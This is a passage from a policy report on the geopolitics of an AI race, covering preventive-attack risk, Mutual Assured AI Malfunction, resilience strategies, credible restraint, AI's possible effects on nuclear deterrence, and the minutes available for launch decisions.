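*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, from the American research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). An earlier working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress continues and ask how governments would react, without trying to predict whether AGI will arrive.

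RAND's researchers used structured judgement, choosing variables that shape the pressure to attack and applying them to three scenarios. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, lists the variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond to terms in the inequality. The fourth matters because a state that expects to fight anyway loses little by starting early.

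A preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will come quickly, and that the first country's advantage will last. Even so, the researchers judge the absolute probability of war to be low. They consider an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent another state's.

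The variables may explain that last finding. A country that already has AGI may have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation, while a country trying to stop a monopoly must act on incomplete evidence against a stronger opponent. But "low" is not quantified, and a number cannot be estimated from three scenarios.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the low estimate. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not use the bomb to stop the Soviet programme. NSC 68, a 1950 review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

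The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect guide to AI, however, because until the first Soviet nuclear test American leaders believed it would last for years. Leaders who expected a rival to catch up within months would have felt more pressure to act.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) whether people who advise governments should fully inform policymakers about how powerful AI could become, or say little and hope for the best. Informing policymakers could make them more willing to attack, and Clark does not think the obvious answer, that people should know, settles the question. Saying little is also risky, because officials who first hear of a shift in power during a crisis will have little time to check whether it is real.

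Fearon himself doubts that AI will produce the kind of shift his theory describes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which favour the stronger side, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. In terms of the inequality, a lead in AI reduces the other side's bargaining power less than it seems, and the cost of war stays enormous.

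He also objects to assuming that AGI's capabilities would be unlimited. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. A useful analysis has to include limits on what AGI could do. One limit he gives is that it could not skip the factories, training and thousands of small decisions needed to turn an idea for a weapon into a working force.

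Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from the study of war. Armies respond to each other's innovations, which limits the easy victories that even a perfect intelligence could win. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Fearon, add that a country with a temporary lead would be unsure how large it was or how long it would last, so it would hesitate to gamble on it.

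These arguments are about real advantages, but Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist whose essay follows Fearon's, makes the main point that leaders act on the advantages they expect. For a war to start, the AI race must give leaders a motive to use force and deterrence must fail to stop them, and both depend on beliefs. Mueller notes that AI companies have strong reasons to encourage high expectations, because these attract investment, and that the American government has a relatively small voice. He advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces.

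Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. Sabotage would damage the research it hoped to exploit. China would have this reason for restraint only as long as its leaders expected copying to keep working. They would be less likely to expect that if an American company kept its best models private for longer.

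The volume's contributors disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk lies in a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster, more open race could reduce it. Miles Brundage thinks speed causes the danger because competitors cut corners on safety and security, and that a state which fears losing its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. The inequality supports Brundage on one point, since a state loses more by waiting when the shift is fast. But a slow shift gives the two countries more years in which someone could misjudge the situation. If the yearly risk of a mistaken attack were 1%, it would add up to about 10% over ten years. A short race would be safer only if its yearly risk were not correspondingly higher. The openness Kreps wants is also hard to reconcile with companies keeping their strongest models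 secret.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2014 Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* that a rising state usually chooses to rise. If its rival can see a build-up and would respond by attacking, the rising state has a reason not to start one. War becomes more likely when the rival cannot see clearly whether a build-up is under way, because the rising state may then risk starting one, and the rival may attack over a programme that does not exist.

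Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to use the threat of preventive attack to promote stability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). According to Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?*, they think a state would have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, whether or not the rival could control it. Losing control would put everyone in danger, while keeping it could give the rival weapons that nobody else could match.

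Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert interference to physical attack, so no state makes the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that this situation already exists, because the incentives for it are already in place, and that governments should make it more stable. They recommend better communication and verification, credible means of sabotage, close observation of rivals, and data centres in remote places where an attack would not kill civilians.

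The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Nuclear retaliation could wait until after an attack, but under MAIM a state must respond before its rival's project succeeds, which makes MAIM mainly deterrence by denial. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic because it depends on both sides being ready to launch a first strike, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful one.

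For the threat to deter, governments have to see what their rivals are doing and know what would provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts most weight on monitoring computing power, chips and data centres, and also mentions the activities of AI scientists. It is less clear about what would provoke an attack. Whether a project is an "aggressive bid" depends on intention, and a data centre that trains a superintelligence may look much like one that runs chatbots. A better threshold is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research in a loop and each generation speeds up the next. This is an activity rather than an intention, but companies already use AI in much of their research, so a government would have to decide how much automation should provoke an attack.

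### Seeing the threshold in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises four objections. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms or training data can matter just as much. Breakthroughs may come faster than spies can report them. The work takes place in many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology, so it may itself cause a crisis.

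The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the first objection. In January 2025 its R1 model surprised senior American officials and many AI developers, because it had needed far less money and equipment than comparable American models. DeepSeek worked openly and published its methods. A government that misses such progress in the open would find secret progress harder to spot.

Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have less data and would face people trying to mislead it.

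The timing test shows how this uncertainty can delay a response. Suppose a rival gains a decisive lead six months after the first visible sign of an all-out bid. If the watching state needs four months to confirm the sign and four more to decide and respond, its response comes two months too late.

The state could respond sooner by checking less, but more of its attacks would hit harmless projects. Suppose one suspicious project in ten is a real bid, and that a two-month check correctly flags 80% of real bids but also flags 20% of harmless projects. After one check, a flagged project has only a 31% chance of being a real bid. If a second, independent and equally accurate check also flags it, the chance rises to 64%. In the earlier example, leaders needed to be about 57% sure before a war was worth starting, so they would need both checks. Skipping the second would bring the response forward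 only to month 6, just as the bid succeeded, and more than two-thirds of such attacks would hit harmless projects.

A state could also save time by setting its threshold for responding earlier, at the construction of a large data centre instead of the start of an intelligence recursion. This brings back the problem of poor measures. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, which Washington might mistake for a race to superintelligence.

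Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge much of this. They say that states need ways to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, and that AI tools could help with verification if AI development later becomes less centralised or needs less computing power. AI Frontiers replies that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Delaney is more optimistic about time in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He thinks a rival will probably be able to notice and respond if superintelligence emerges over months or years.

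Deterrence can also work without certain detection. A fairly small chance of being caught may deter a state from a secret bid if it has a lot to lose. This is the strongest defence of MAIM against the objections about observation. Its weakness is that the attacking state also has to decide under uncertainty. If a 31% chance would not justify an attack, the threat to attack on that evidence is not credible, and a rival may expect the state to hesitate.

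The last useful moment for a response may also come before anyone can tell how capable the finished model will be. A trained model is easy to copy, so an attack on the original data centre achieves much less once training is over. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could use it to block their attack.

### Attribution and escalation

Small attacks are easier to carry out than large ones and harder to trace. Mueller thinks a state could not bomb American AI facilities anonymously but might be able to conceal a cyberattack or sabotage. A government that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. The victim may have trouble telling whether it was attacked at all, since complex software and hardware also fail on their own. It could mistake an attack for a fault and miss any intended warning, or mistake a fault for an attack and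 retaliate against an innocent country.

Concealment is a problem for MAIM because sabotage deters the victim from trying again only if the victim knows that a rival stopped its project and why. The saboteur wants to hide this to avoid retaliation. A state can announce a general policy of sabotage and deny each case, but the policy makes the denials less believable, and the denials weaken the deterrent.

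*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique by three RAND researchers, which Mazarr summarises in a later essay. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack them is not believable. They also argue that intelligence would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for starting one. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough.

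The argument about targets is weaker than the rest. MAIM's defenders can answer that a state needs to disrupt only the leading project, which may depend on a few very large data centres. But disrupting one project would leave its American competitors free to carry on, so the attack may not work. A series of attacks on all of them would look much more like a war, so a threat to carry them out would be less believable.

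AI Frontiers describes how fear of such attacks could reinforce itself. Each side thinks that looking close to superintelligence will prompt the other to attack, so it considers attacking first, and it knows that the other is reasoning the same way. This is Schelling's problem of the two gunmen, except that neither can see whether the other has a gun. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds in game models of the race that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium and that the option of a pre-emptive strike adds instability. When the models also include shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control, the countries cooperate under some conditions.

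A simpler RAND model shows why neither country would slow down to avoid the problem. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or faster and less safely. If the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate, even though both may have been better off at the normal pace. The model gives the country that comes second a positive payoff and no option to attack. Preventive war becomes a concern when leaders think coming second would be a disaster.

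Mazarr doubts that either side will see a last chance to act, because he doesn't expect a single decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to produce real advantages in areas that depend on experiments or factories. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

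His argument works well against the idea of a sudden leap, but the commitment problem can arise without one. A state need only expect larger losses over the next year or so than a war or an act of sabotage would cause. The length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling every few months, so many small steps can add up to a large change within a year. His point that armies and industries adopt AI slowly is therefore the more important part of his case. It is least reassuring about cyber operations and AI research, where adoption is quick.

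### Surviving an attack

A rival has less reason to attempt a preventive attack if it cannot achieve much. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare ways of countering AI-enabled weapons as these develop. They draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. AGI Rideout aims to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

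The strategy gives both countries less reason to attack. Resilience lowers the value of attacking the United States, because its research would soon recover. Countermeasures make falling behind less harmful to the United States, so it would have less reason to attack China. Neither depends on knowing exactly how close a rival is to AGI, which is a great advantage over MAIM when progress is fast and hard to observe.

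Mueller's earlier essay identifies several drawbacks of protection. A country has to pay most of the cost in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Security measures and duplicate facilities can slow research, so companies that believe they are in a race will resist them. AI also offers many targets, including data centres, power supplies, software and people, and an attacker can choose the least protected. But most protective measures threaten nobody, and better methods of tracing attacks help in almost any strategy.

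Protection can still alarm a rival that has been counting on sabotage as a last resort. If China believed that it could stop a dangerous American project today but not in two years, the construction itself would give it a limited time in which to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors, unlike Frelinger and Mueller, would leave data centres exposed enough to reassure the other side. A government cannot fully achieve both protection and reassurance. Resilience seems the safer choice because it does not require a rival to judge correctly when to attack, but it would be less provocative if both countries built it at about the same time.

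Mazarr proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would invest in intelligence, society-wide defences and enough AI research to avoid falling far behind. He accepts that the promises would not be enough on their own, because the two governments trust each other too little.

### Making restraint believable

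A rival may fear what a country will do with superior AI more than the AI itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use superior AI to "trample" them, meaning to destroy them as independent states. They do not assume that AI will make trampling possible, but a foreign government could still risk a war to prevent it if that government believed AI might.

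They divide the difficulty into two problems. The "power shift problem" is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, in which a penalty that would restrain the United States today might have no effect once it had outgrown all its rivals. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. A sincere president may leave office, and overwhelming power may change the aims of the people who hold it.

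Most of the usual ways to show good faith work badly under these conditions. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one by avoiding a preventive attack, so it will also spend money on a gesture of restraint, and rivals cannot use the gesture to tell the two apart. Public promises put a country's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to.

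Patell and Guest see more potential in costs that the United States would bear only if it broke its word. For example, it might place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it did so. This would give it a material reason to comply that does not depend on anyone's disapproval. But the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and assets that seem vast today could be relatively small after AI had transformed the economy.

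The most convincing measure would make it impossible for the leading country to trample others. Developers could try to build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, or that refuse to use them even on government orders. Nobody yet knows how to make refusals fully reliable, and someone with access to a model can often remove them cheaply. The limits would also have to cover every later system the AI helped to build, as well as inventions that work without it. Other countries would need to verify all this and make sure no secret model existed. Permanent limits might also be dangerous, because people could not correct them if they turned out to be wrong.

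For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Regular diplomacy could show whether intentions were changing. Companies could write respect for national sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. New rules inside the government could make it harder for a few people to misuse the most powerful systems.

These measures may be enough because a rival will usually be uncertain about the threat. Suppose it would attack if it saw more than a 20% risk that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain the advantage and thinks abuse is 50% likely, restraint has to reduce the risk by more than half. But if it sees only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States will reach it if so, the same 50% chance of abuse makes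 the total risk 12.5%. Modest reassurance could then keep the risk below 20% as AI improves and the first two probabilities rise.

The leader's restraint also has to last only until the rival catches up or becomes safe in some other way. If a follower needs 12 months to match the leader, a two-year guarantee may be as good as a permanent one. If faster progress widens the lead, a temporary guarantee becomes harder to rely on. Faster progress also leaves less time to earn trust, and Mueller warns that reputations change slowly. A government that waited to build trust until its lead frightened its rival would have had no chance to show restraint beforehand.

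## Whether rapid AI progress could weaken nuclear retaliation

A country that falls behind in AI can still protect itself if it can answer an attack with nuclear weapons. AI might undermine that ability by helping an attacker find and destroy the weapons, by disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or by improving defences against the missiles that survive. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, discussed these routes in a November 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours and concluded that deterrence would probably survive. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), published by the same foundation, that by the mid-2030s a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic.

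Both accounts describe a contest between an attacker's new methods and a defender's countermeasures, so much depends on which side can change faster.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear targets, such as silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one survives.

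| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that at least one of 100 survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% | 5 |
| 99% | 63% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 1% | 0.01 |

A single surviving submarine can be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy writes that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. That upper limit is closer to the capacity of an American submarine than to that of a Russian Borei-class submarine, which carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, for a maximum of 96.

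Independence is a strong assumption because the attacker would use the same satellites, software and maps against many targets. In the extreme case, the only possible failure is a fault that has a 1% chance of occurring and ruins the whole attack. The attacker still has a 99% chance of destroying each target, but it now has a 99% chance of destroying all 100 and a 1% chance of destroying none. For a given success rate against each target, shared faults make a perfect strike more likely, but if the strike fails, far more targets survive.

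The attacker also has no good way to measure the shared risk. Engineers can test a missile by firing it many times, but nobody can rehearse the whole attack against an opponent's real submarines, decoys and networks. If leaders think there is a 5% chance that the opponent has fooled their tracking system, they can't be more than 95% confident that the strike will work, however accurate their missiles are.

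Firing more missiles at each target doesn't solve this. If one missile has a 90% chance of destroying a target, two independent missiles have a 99% chance. But if half of the misses happen because the attacker has the wrong location, the second missile will miss in those cases too, and the chance rises only to about 95%. On average, about five of 100 targets then survive instead of one.

Shared faults can hurt the defender too. If all its launchers depend on one network and the attacker has a 10% chance of disabling it, there is a 10% chance that none of them gets an order. Adding a second network that is equally hard to disable but has unrelated weaknesses would reduce that to 1%.

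### Finding submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI might help navies find them by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes, and by picking out patterns that analysts miss.

Ocean noise limits what better software can detect. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a more sensitive detector also produces more false alarms. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres. Suppose a navy divides 40 million square kilometres of ocean into squares 10 kilometres across and searches each square once. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it would get 400 false contacts along with perhaps ten real submarines. AI that cut the rate tenfold would still leave 40 false contacts, and the real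 submarines would keep moving while the navy checked each contact.

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and the gain was incremental. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Pimpale disagrees about satellites. He notes that radar can detect a moving submarine's wake in some conditions, and that laser sensors can find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But he accepts that only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously. Small drones have limited power and trouble communicating underwater, so continuous tracking is the weakest part of his case.

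Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study, that the task of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable".

Defenders have some advantages in adapting. China and Russia keep their missile submarines near home, in waters that their own ships and aircraft protect. Stefanick argues that new sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain there than off a distant enemy's coast, so they will probably protect submarines more than they threaten them. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them with, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985. A defender can also confuse searchers cheaply by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

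### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges and under netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and there are enough photographs of the trucks to train software to recognise them.

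Finding a launcher isn't enough, though. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the launcher can move while the attacker passes on its location and carries out the strike. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys vehicles within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs roughly 100 warheads to cover that area. Halving the delay cuts the number to about 25, while a launcher that drives 40% faster over the full half hour raises it to about 200. These figures overstate how many warheads the attacker needs, because launchers mostly have to stay on roads.

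A large constellation of radar satellites could see through cloud and darkness, which would defeat some older ways of hiding. The defender could respond with decoys, more netting or more tunnels, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

In peacetime, however, Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrisons at known locations. Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, but it would have to hit everything else before the defender could launch. A government can make such an attack much harder, without building anything new, by sending more launchers and submarines out on patrol.

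### Disabling command networks

An attacker could try to stop the order to use nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. AI could help find flaws in their software, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command networks.

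Some parts of a nuclear command system are beyond the reach of any software. A bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct nuclear hit, and governments use several networks with different equipment. They also plan for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leadership was dead, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

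Even Pimpale thinks an outright hack of launch-on-warning systems is unlikely. He expects AI to help attackers confuse or delay a response, and a delay of minutes could matter if missiles were already on their way. But an attacker would have to prepare its malware using a model of a secret network, and gaining long-term access to the real network would risk discovery and a crisis.

Engineers can often repair a known flaw quickly, so the danger comes from flaws that only the attacker knows about. AI can help either side find such flaws first.

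### Stopping the missiles that survive

Good missile defences would let an attacker tolerate a first strike that left some enemy weapons intact. The defences would have to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and destroy them, all within about 30 minutes. According to Pimpale, the current American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If one fully loaded Borei-class submarine survived and launched all 96 warheads, the interceptors would stop about 24 of them on average.

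AI could improve tracking and help tell warheads from decoys, but the retaliating country controls much of the evidence that the software would learn from. It can disguise its missile tests, stage misleading ones, or add decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors.

Pimpale's main argument is about the cost of interceptors relative to missiles. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend more than the attacker. That would reverse if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000. He thinks AI could make a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in space affordable by automating design, testing and paperwork.

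His own figures suggest a smaller saving. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up 49% to 69% of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80% as well, and his $100,000 interceptor implies a hundredfold reduction. He replies that design and testing also account for most of the price of parts. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. This argument may hold for specialised parts, but it is less convincing for launches, fuel and factory work.

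### How long a gap could last

Nuclear forces change slowly. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, reports that life-extension programmes, which refurbish old warheads, typically take a decade even when the changes are modest. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century.

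Such programmes depend on a forecast of what science will make possible over those decades, and AI makes the forecast less reliable. Generous and colleagues give the example of predicting the shapes of proteins. In a regular competition, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved in 2020. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that submarines will be safe for decades, but a weaker one where the forecasts rest on physical limits that AI can't change by speeding up research, such as the fact that seawater blocks radar.

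A defender doesn't need a new warhead to hide an old one, however. If both clocks start when the attacker begins its project, the gap in protection lasts for:

**detection delay + time to adapt − time the attacker needs to make the method work**

A negative result means that the countermeasure is ready first. The table compares two advances, with illustrative numbers.

| | Better software for existing satellites | A new satellite constellation |
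|---|---|---|
| Attacker's development time | 6 months | 48 months |
| Defender's detection delay | 9 months | 6 months |
| Result if decoys and dispersal take 3 months | gap of 6 months | ready 39 months early |
| Result if only a ten-year programme will do | gap of more than 10 years | gap of 6½ years |

If AI halved the time needed to build the constellation, decoys would still be ready 15 months before it. The data-analysis software is more worrying, although it may be a smaller advance. Winter-Levy notes that everyone can see satellites being launched, but a rival might not know that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already collected.

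The Cold War offers an example of each kind of response. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, although it eventually built quieter boats and kept more of them near home. The United States acted earlier when it feared Soviet missile defences. According to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, government scientists warned in 1961 that American missiles might not reliably get through after 1963. The Air Force sped up its work on decoys and other countermeasures that year.

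So a gap can open even if every new method eventually meets an effective countermeasure. But an attacker can use that gap only if others are open at the same time. If submarines, launchers and command networks were each vulnerable a fifth of the time, independently of one another, all three would be vulnerable at once less than 1% of the time. A single AI lead could, however, open several gaps together. Pimpale points out that the same radar constellation could look for both submarines and launchers.

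### Whether deterrence would survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani base their case mainly on how certain an attacker would need to be. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to believe that the system had correctly identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds of nuclear weapons in an attack that nobody had been able to test. The attacker would also need time to check its new capability, write plans and train people, so an advantage of a few months might disappear before any leader trusted the capability.

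They are less confident about a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They think technical limits and slow institutions would still restrain an attacker, but accept that such speed could change the balance.

Pimpale replies that the country with better AI can answer each countermeasure faster than its rival can produce the next. He estimates that a country could achieve a disarming capability two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. That is too little time to build a new class of submarine but enough to build many decoys and tunnels. The lead would also have to last. China has trailed the United States in AI by about seven months on average. If that gap held, China would get similar savings in design long before an American constellation was complete. Pimpale's argument depends heavily on his expectation that the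 lead will grow as AI speeds up its own development and companies guard their secrets better.

However, his dates may be too late for software. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, but by November 2026 the best models could already finish about half of the week-long software tasks in tests. Factories and launch sites have not sped up in the same way.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a successful strike. If a strike destroyed 95% of 300 warheads, 15 would remain. Many scholars think that even a few surviving warheads would deter any sane attacker, so being able to destroy 95% would change little. But American policy has long put some value on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who held that view might take greater risks in a crisis even without believing that a strike would destroy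 every warhead.

On balance, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case for the next several years. The attacker must solve several hard problems together, while the defender can often restore the attacker's doubt with cheap measures. Their case is weakest if AI greatly improves the analysis of existing data and the defender does not notice in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers, but they expect the race itself to make nuclear relations less stable.

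### Confidence and risky uses of AI

A government may react to a threat to its nuclear forces long before the threat is real. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating early warning or putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. A confident state has little to gain from faster systems that it can't trust. A state that fears losing its forces may accept a higher risk of accidents for a better chance of retaliating.

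Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia's interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, is consistent with his argument, because Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's. Autocrats may have a further motive to automate if they doubt that their officers would obey an order to launch. Horowitz presents these ideas as theory, since armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems.

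Horowitz expects people to trust a new system too much at first and too little after it disappoints them, until experience teaches them what it can do. The early stage is the most dangerous because a government may rely on a warning system that still makes serious mistakes. Rapid progress could shorten that stage by making systems more reliable, but it could also return operators to it each time a new model replaces the one they had learned to judge.

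He also cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers predicted, on average, that AI would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. AI was making new mathematical discoveries within nine years. Governments that planned around the slower forecast may now quickly lose confidence in their forces, even if no one can find their submarines.

Some measures that protect nuclear forces carry their own risks. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and submarines that communicate less are harder to control. Leaders who fear losing contact may authorize junior commanders to launch. Decoys, tunnels and separate communications networks are safer because they help weapons survive without making anyone quicker to use them. Generous and colleagues would go further and prepare a wide variety of weapons with different weaknesses, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but they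 admit that this could start an arms race.

Horowitz proposes that nuclear states agree to keep humans in control of every decision to launch. The states least sure of their ability to retaliate would have the most reason to refuse.

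## Decisions in a crisis when machines act faster than people

A promise to keep humans in control of every nuclear launch is worth little if they have no time to think. An American president may have only minutes to decide, because the United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles after an attack has begun but before the warheads arrive. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, new presidents learn that they can order a launch alone, that the order reaches the forces within minutes, and that nobody can call it back if the alarm turns out to be false.

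### From warning to launch

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, says an infrared satellite first detects the rocket's hot plume one minute after launch. The satellite sends its data straight to several military command centres, where officers have to judge whether the attack is real. Ground radars can confirm the attack only later, once the missiles rise above the horizon.

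If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. The advisers describe the attack, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, sets out the options (Congressional Research Service, 2024). *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* estimates that this briefing may last less than a minute and that the president may have fewer than ten minutes to choose.

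Crews can launch land-based missiles within about two minutes of the order, but a missile that has just left its silo is still vulnerable to nearby nuclear explosions. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, cites a 1975 RAND report's estimate that it takes about seven minutes from the president's decision for the missiles to reach a safe height. By that estimate, the president must decide by minute 23.

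A missile from a submarine near the American coast might need only 10 to 15 minutes, depending on how far inland its target lies.

| | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Satellite detects the launch | minute 1 | minute 1 |
| Last moment to order a launch | minute 23 | minute 8 |
| Time to confirm, confer and decide | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |

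In the first case, a president who takes ten minutes to decide leaves the staff 12 minutes to confirm the attack and set up the call. In the second, the total is less than ten minutes. Short warning time is an old problem. A 1968 history of the Strategic Air Command in the Archive's documents suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos.

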